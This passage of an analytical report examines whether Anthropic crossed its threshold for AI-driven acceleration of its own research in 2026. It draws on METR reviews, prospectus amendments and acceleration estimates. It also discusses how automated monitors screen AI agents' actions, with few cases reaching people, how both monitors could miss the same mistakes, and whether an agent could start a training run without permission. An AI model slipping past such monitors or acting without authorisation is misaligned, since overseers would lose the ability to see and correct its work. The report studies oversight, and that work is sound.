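When METR reviewed this argument in May, it agreed with the conclusion but not with how Anthropic had reached it. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which would shift the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points. More seriously, Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR found this situation at Anthropic later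 in the year.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release. The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence only because many outsiders use the model, so it would be no evidence at all about an unreleased one.

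METR then revised its review to allow for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds the conclusion inadequately supported. METR confirmed that February's conclusion had been right about the model it covered, but by then it was out of date, because Anthropic's researchers had been using the more capable Mythos Preview since March at the latest.

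### August and November: a factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR's review gives February's rating as "very low", so the rating had probably risen a step. The blogger also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models got nearly everything right. Such tests can no longer show that a model lacks an ability, so Anthropic had to rely more on its rate of progress.

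Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among the changes since February. The new version, from July, requires progress at double the pace Anthropic could manage without much help from AI.

Anthropic concluded that it had not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining it.

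In November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the last day the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

METR had also seen a private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic had publicly put the factor at "less than" 2, which was literally true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. A reader of that version could reasonably have assumed the factor was much lower. If the July figure was as uncertain as METR's estimate for October, the true factor could have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned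 towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

### How "not yet" became "met"

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus, and Zvi gives the figure from the Opus 5.5 system card:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5 |
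| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected |

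The September figure is a lower bound, so it is consistent with a factor of 2 but does not establish one. The last two entries can also both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's progress.

There is a good reason to let Anthropic count a doubling it only expects. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over, so a company that waits for the scores will respond late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a trend. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic had redacted them. METR could still compare those forecasts with the models' actual scores later and publish only how accurate they were. The public would then know whether Anthropic's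 expectations are a sound basis for a safety decision.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed

Before Anthropic announced its decision, Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted by Zvi, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. She based this on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. Her colleagues at METR were judging the models of 15 July, whereas she had an assessment that ran to late October, which explains why she seems to contradict them.

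Her reading is defensible, but the published numbers don't prove it. METR's factor of 1.9 for October compares the past year with Anthropic's earlier trend, which METR suspects was unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace the company has sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was 10% above the earlier trend, the factor falls to 1.7. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which a yearly average would partly hide. An observed doubling by October is therefore about as likely as not.

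The policy's other two conditions are easier to meet. The first is that AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and METR thinks it caused most of the acceleration. The second is that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the year ahead. METR was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

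Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR but did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy. Five days later, the second amendment gave Anthropic's conclusion but did not include the analysis. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. It is unclear whether Anthropic had published the promised report by early December.

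The sceptics mostly question what caused the speed-up. Dean Ball objected that Anthropic had vastly increased the computing power it uses to run its models. Others distrust what staff say about their own productivity, a doubt that predates METR's assessment. *wunan's shortform* cites an earlier system card in which heavy users of Claude reported a median productivity gain of 2x and an average above 3x. A reply dismissed the numbers because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the risk of rapid progress seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Zvi.

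These doubts weaken METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration more than they affect whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. Even if the true share were 50%, AI would still have caused a substantial part of the acceleration. A sceptic trying to show that Anthropic remained below its threshold would do better to challenge the factor of 1.9, particularly its baseline, or to ask Anthropic to justify its forecasts.

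### What changed after the announcement

On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Anthropic had also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that a safety incident had not caused the delay, and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic's policy did not require either measure.

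The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how often new models arrive. The three unreleased models METR examined finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so they came one to two months apart on average. If each was ready to help with research as soon as its training ended, a 14-day wait would take up a quarter to a half of the time before the next one was ready. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a model would usually have a successor before it could start work, and researchers would always be using one that was at least a generation old. A 14-day wait therefore slows the loop only modestly, but it gives people some time to examine a model before it affects the next.

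### The checks applied to Anthropic

The verdicts below are for October and November 2026, and the last column gives the main reason for doubt:

| Check | Verdict | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Claude produces some of the training data | High | Nobody outside knows whether it chooses data better than a human rule would |
| Source of objectives | People still choose the research directions | Moderate | Anthropic has not published who writes and changes its rewards and tests |
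| Breadth of use | Very wide inside the company, with Claude leading 26% of AI research in August | High for wide use, moderate for the figure | Claude rated the work itself |
| Acceleration | Faster progress on well-specified tasks, by a factor near 2 | High that progress sped up, low that the factor reached 2 | The baseline may have been slow |
| Share due to AI | Probably more than half | Moderate to low | Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning |
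| Self-sustaining feedback | Not established | Low either way | Nobody has measured how much a better model adds to research |
| Human approval | People supervise the work, but how well they understand it is unknown | Moderate for supervision | No outsider has tested their understanding |

The best public figures on human approval are about monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that an automated monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before they carry it out. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and found that the monitor had blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

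So people examined roughly 220 of these cases in a month with a billion decisions. That isn't necessarily negligent, since most of the decisions were probably trivial and engineers also review agents' work in other ways. But it means AI does nearly all the routine monitoring of AI, and the figures would look just as good if both monitors missed the same kind of mistake. The figures also concern misbehaviour, but an agent can follow every rule and still produce a change to the training method that no one at the company understands. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

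METR did not find significant bottlenecks, which makes continued acceleration more likely. This doesn't establish that the feedback is self-sustaining, because improvements may still get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast deserves attention, but the figures it relies on measure how much Anthropic uses Claude.

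### Which thresholds the same facts meet

Anthropic's position looks very different depending on which threshold an assessor applies:

| Threshold | Met? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI into model development | Yes | Claude writes code and produces training data for its successors |
| AI improves AI development, and the improved AI contributes more to the next round | Probably | METR credits AI with most of the speed-up, but nobody has published a controlled comparison of two models |
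| Anthropic's doubling of pace, as observed | Disputed | The estimates are 1.97 for July and 1.9 for October |
| Anthropic's doubling of pace, as expected | Yes, according to Anthropic | Its forecasts are not public |
| Anthropic's replacement of all research staff | No | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close |
| OpenAI's High level | Probably | Claude already does large parts of most research tasks |
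| OpenAI's Critical level, by speed | No | It requires a factor of 5 for several months, and METR's range for Anthropic ends near 3 |
| The first threshold of Clymer and colleagues | Probably | AI would have to double productivity, and estimates run from 1.6 to 12 |
| Beijing red line | Unknown | Anthropic has not said whether an agent could start a training run without permission |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Unknown | The estimates are too rough |
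| Strong recursion | No | Models cannot yet build their successors without people |

Amodei confirmed the last point on 30 November, though he said models could become capable of it "in the near future". Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also stresses that Anthropic's announcement did not mean it had developed an AI that improves itself autonomously. In November, one person could therefore correctly report that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for the onset of dramatic RSI, while another correctly reported that RSI had not begun. Readers could tell that both were right only if both reports named the threshold they used.

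The table also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Under OpenAI's factor of 5, Anthropic's pace would not have triggered a halt at any time in 2026. A threshold of 1.5 might have required a response by September, when Anthropic's own estimate was at least that high.

### Where the judging went wrong

Anthropic made every official decision about its own threshold, and METR found a counting error in one of Anthropic's reports and an understatement in the other. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Zvi. METR instead reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. METR is also not entirely independent of the companies it assesses, because it uses the model access they provide for its own research and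 engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic also had business reasons to care about the answer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as making RSI the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A company that sells shares also has a legal incentive to disclose any risk that might later hurt investors. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change on 10 November reflected new evidence and how much reflected caution about the filing. A body with no stake in the share sale could have made the decision on a fixed date and given its reasons in a safety report.

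The evidence was also consistently older than the models in use. METR's review of the August report came out 113 days after the last day the report covered, and two more unreleased models had finished training by then. Averaging progress over a long period causes a similar delay, even when the data are current. Anthropic could reduce both problems by publishing a short update whenever a new model starts to help with research and reporting its latest rate of progress alongside the average.

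Anthropic's policy compares the present pace with the fastest "sustained" one, but the public discussion of the threshold gives no number of months for measuring either. Suppose a company's pace rises steadily from 1 in October 2025 to 3 in October 2026. The pace reaches 2 in April, its average over the previous six months reaches 2 in July, and its average over the previous twelve months reaches 2 only in October, when the pace itself has already tripled. Any of these dates could reasonably count as when the company doubled its pace, so the company should choose the period before it sees the data. Otherwise it can pick whichever date suits it.

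The hardest of these problems to fix is that Anthropic withheld evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is a serious reason not to publish that material, but it doesn't rule out showing it to more people in confidence. Much of the evidence is open to interpretation, so a second group with the same access might reach a different verdict. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi supports the idea. Congress could then give the full report to reviewers Anthropic did not choose, without making it public.
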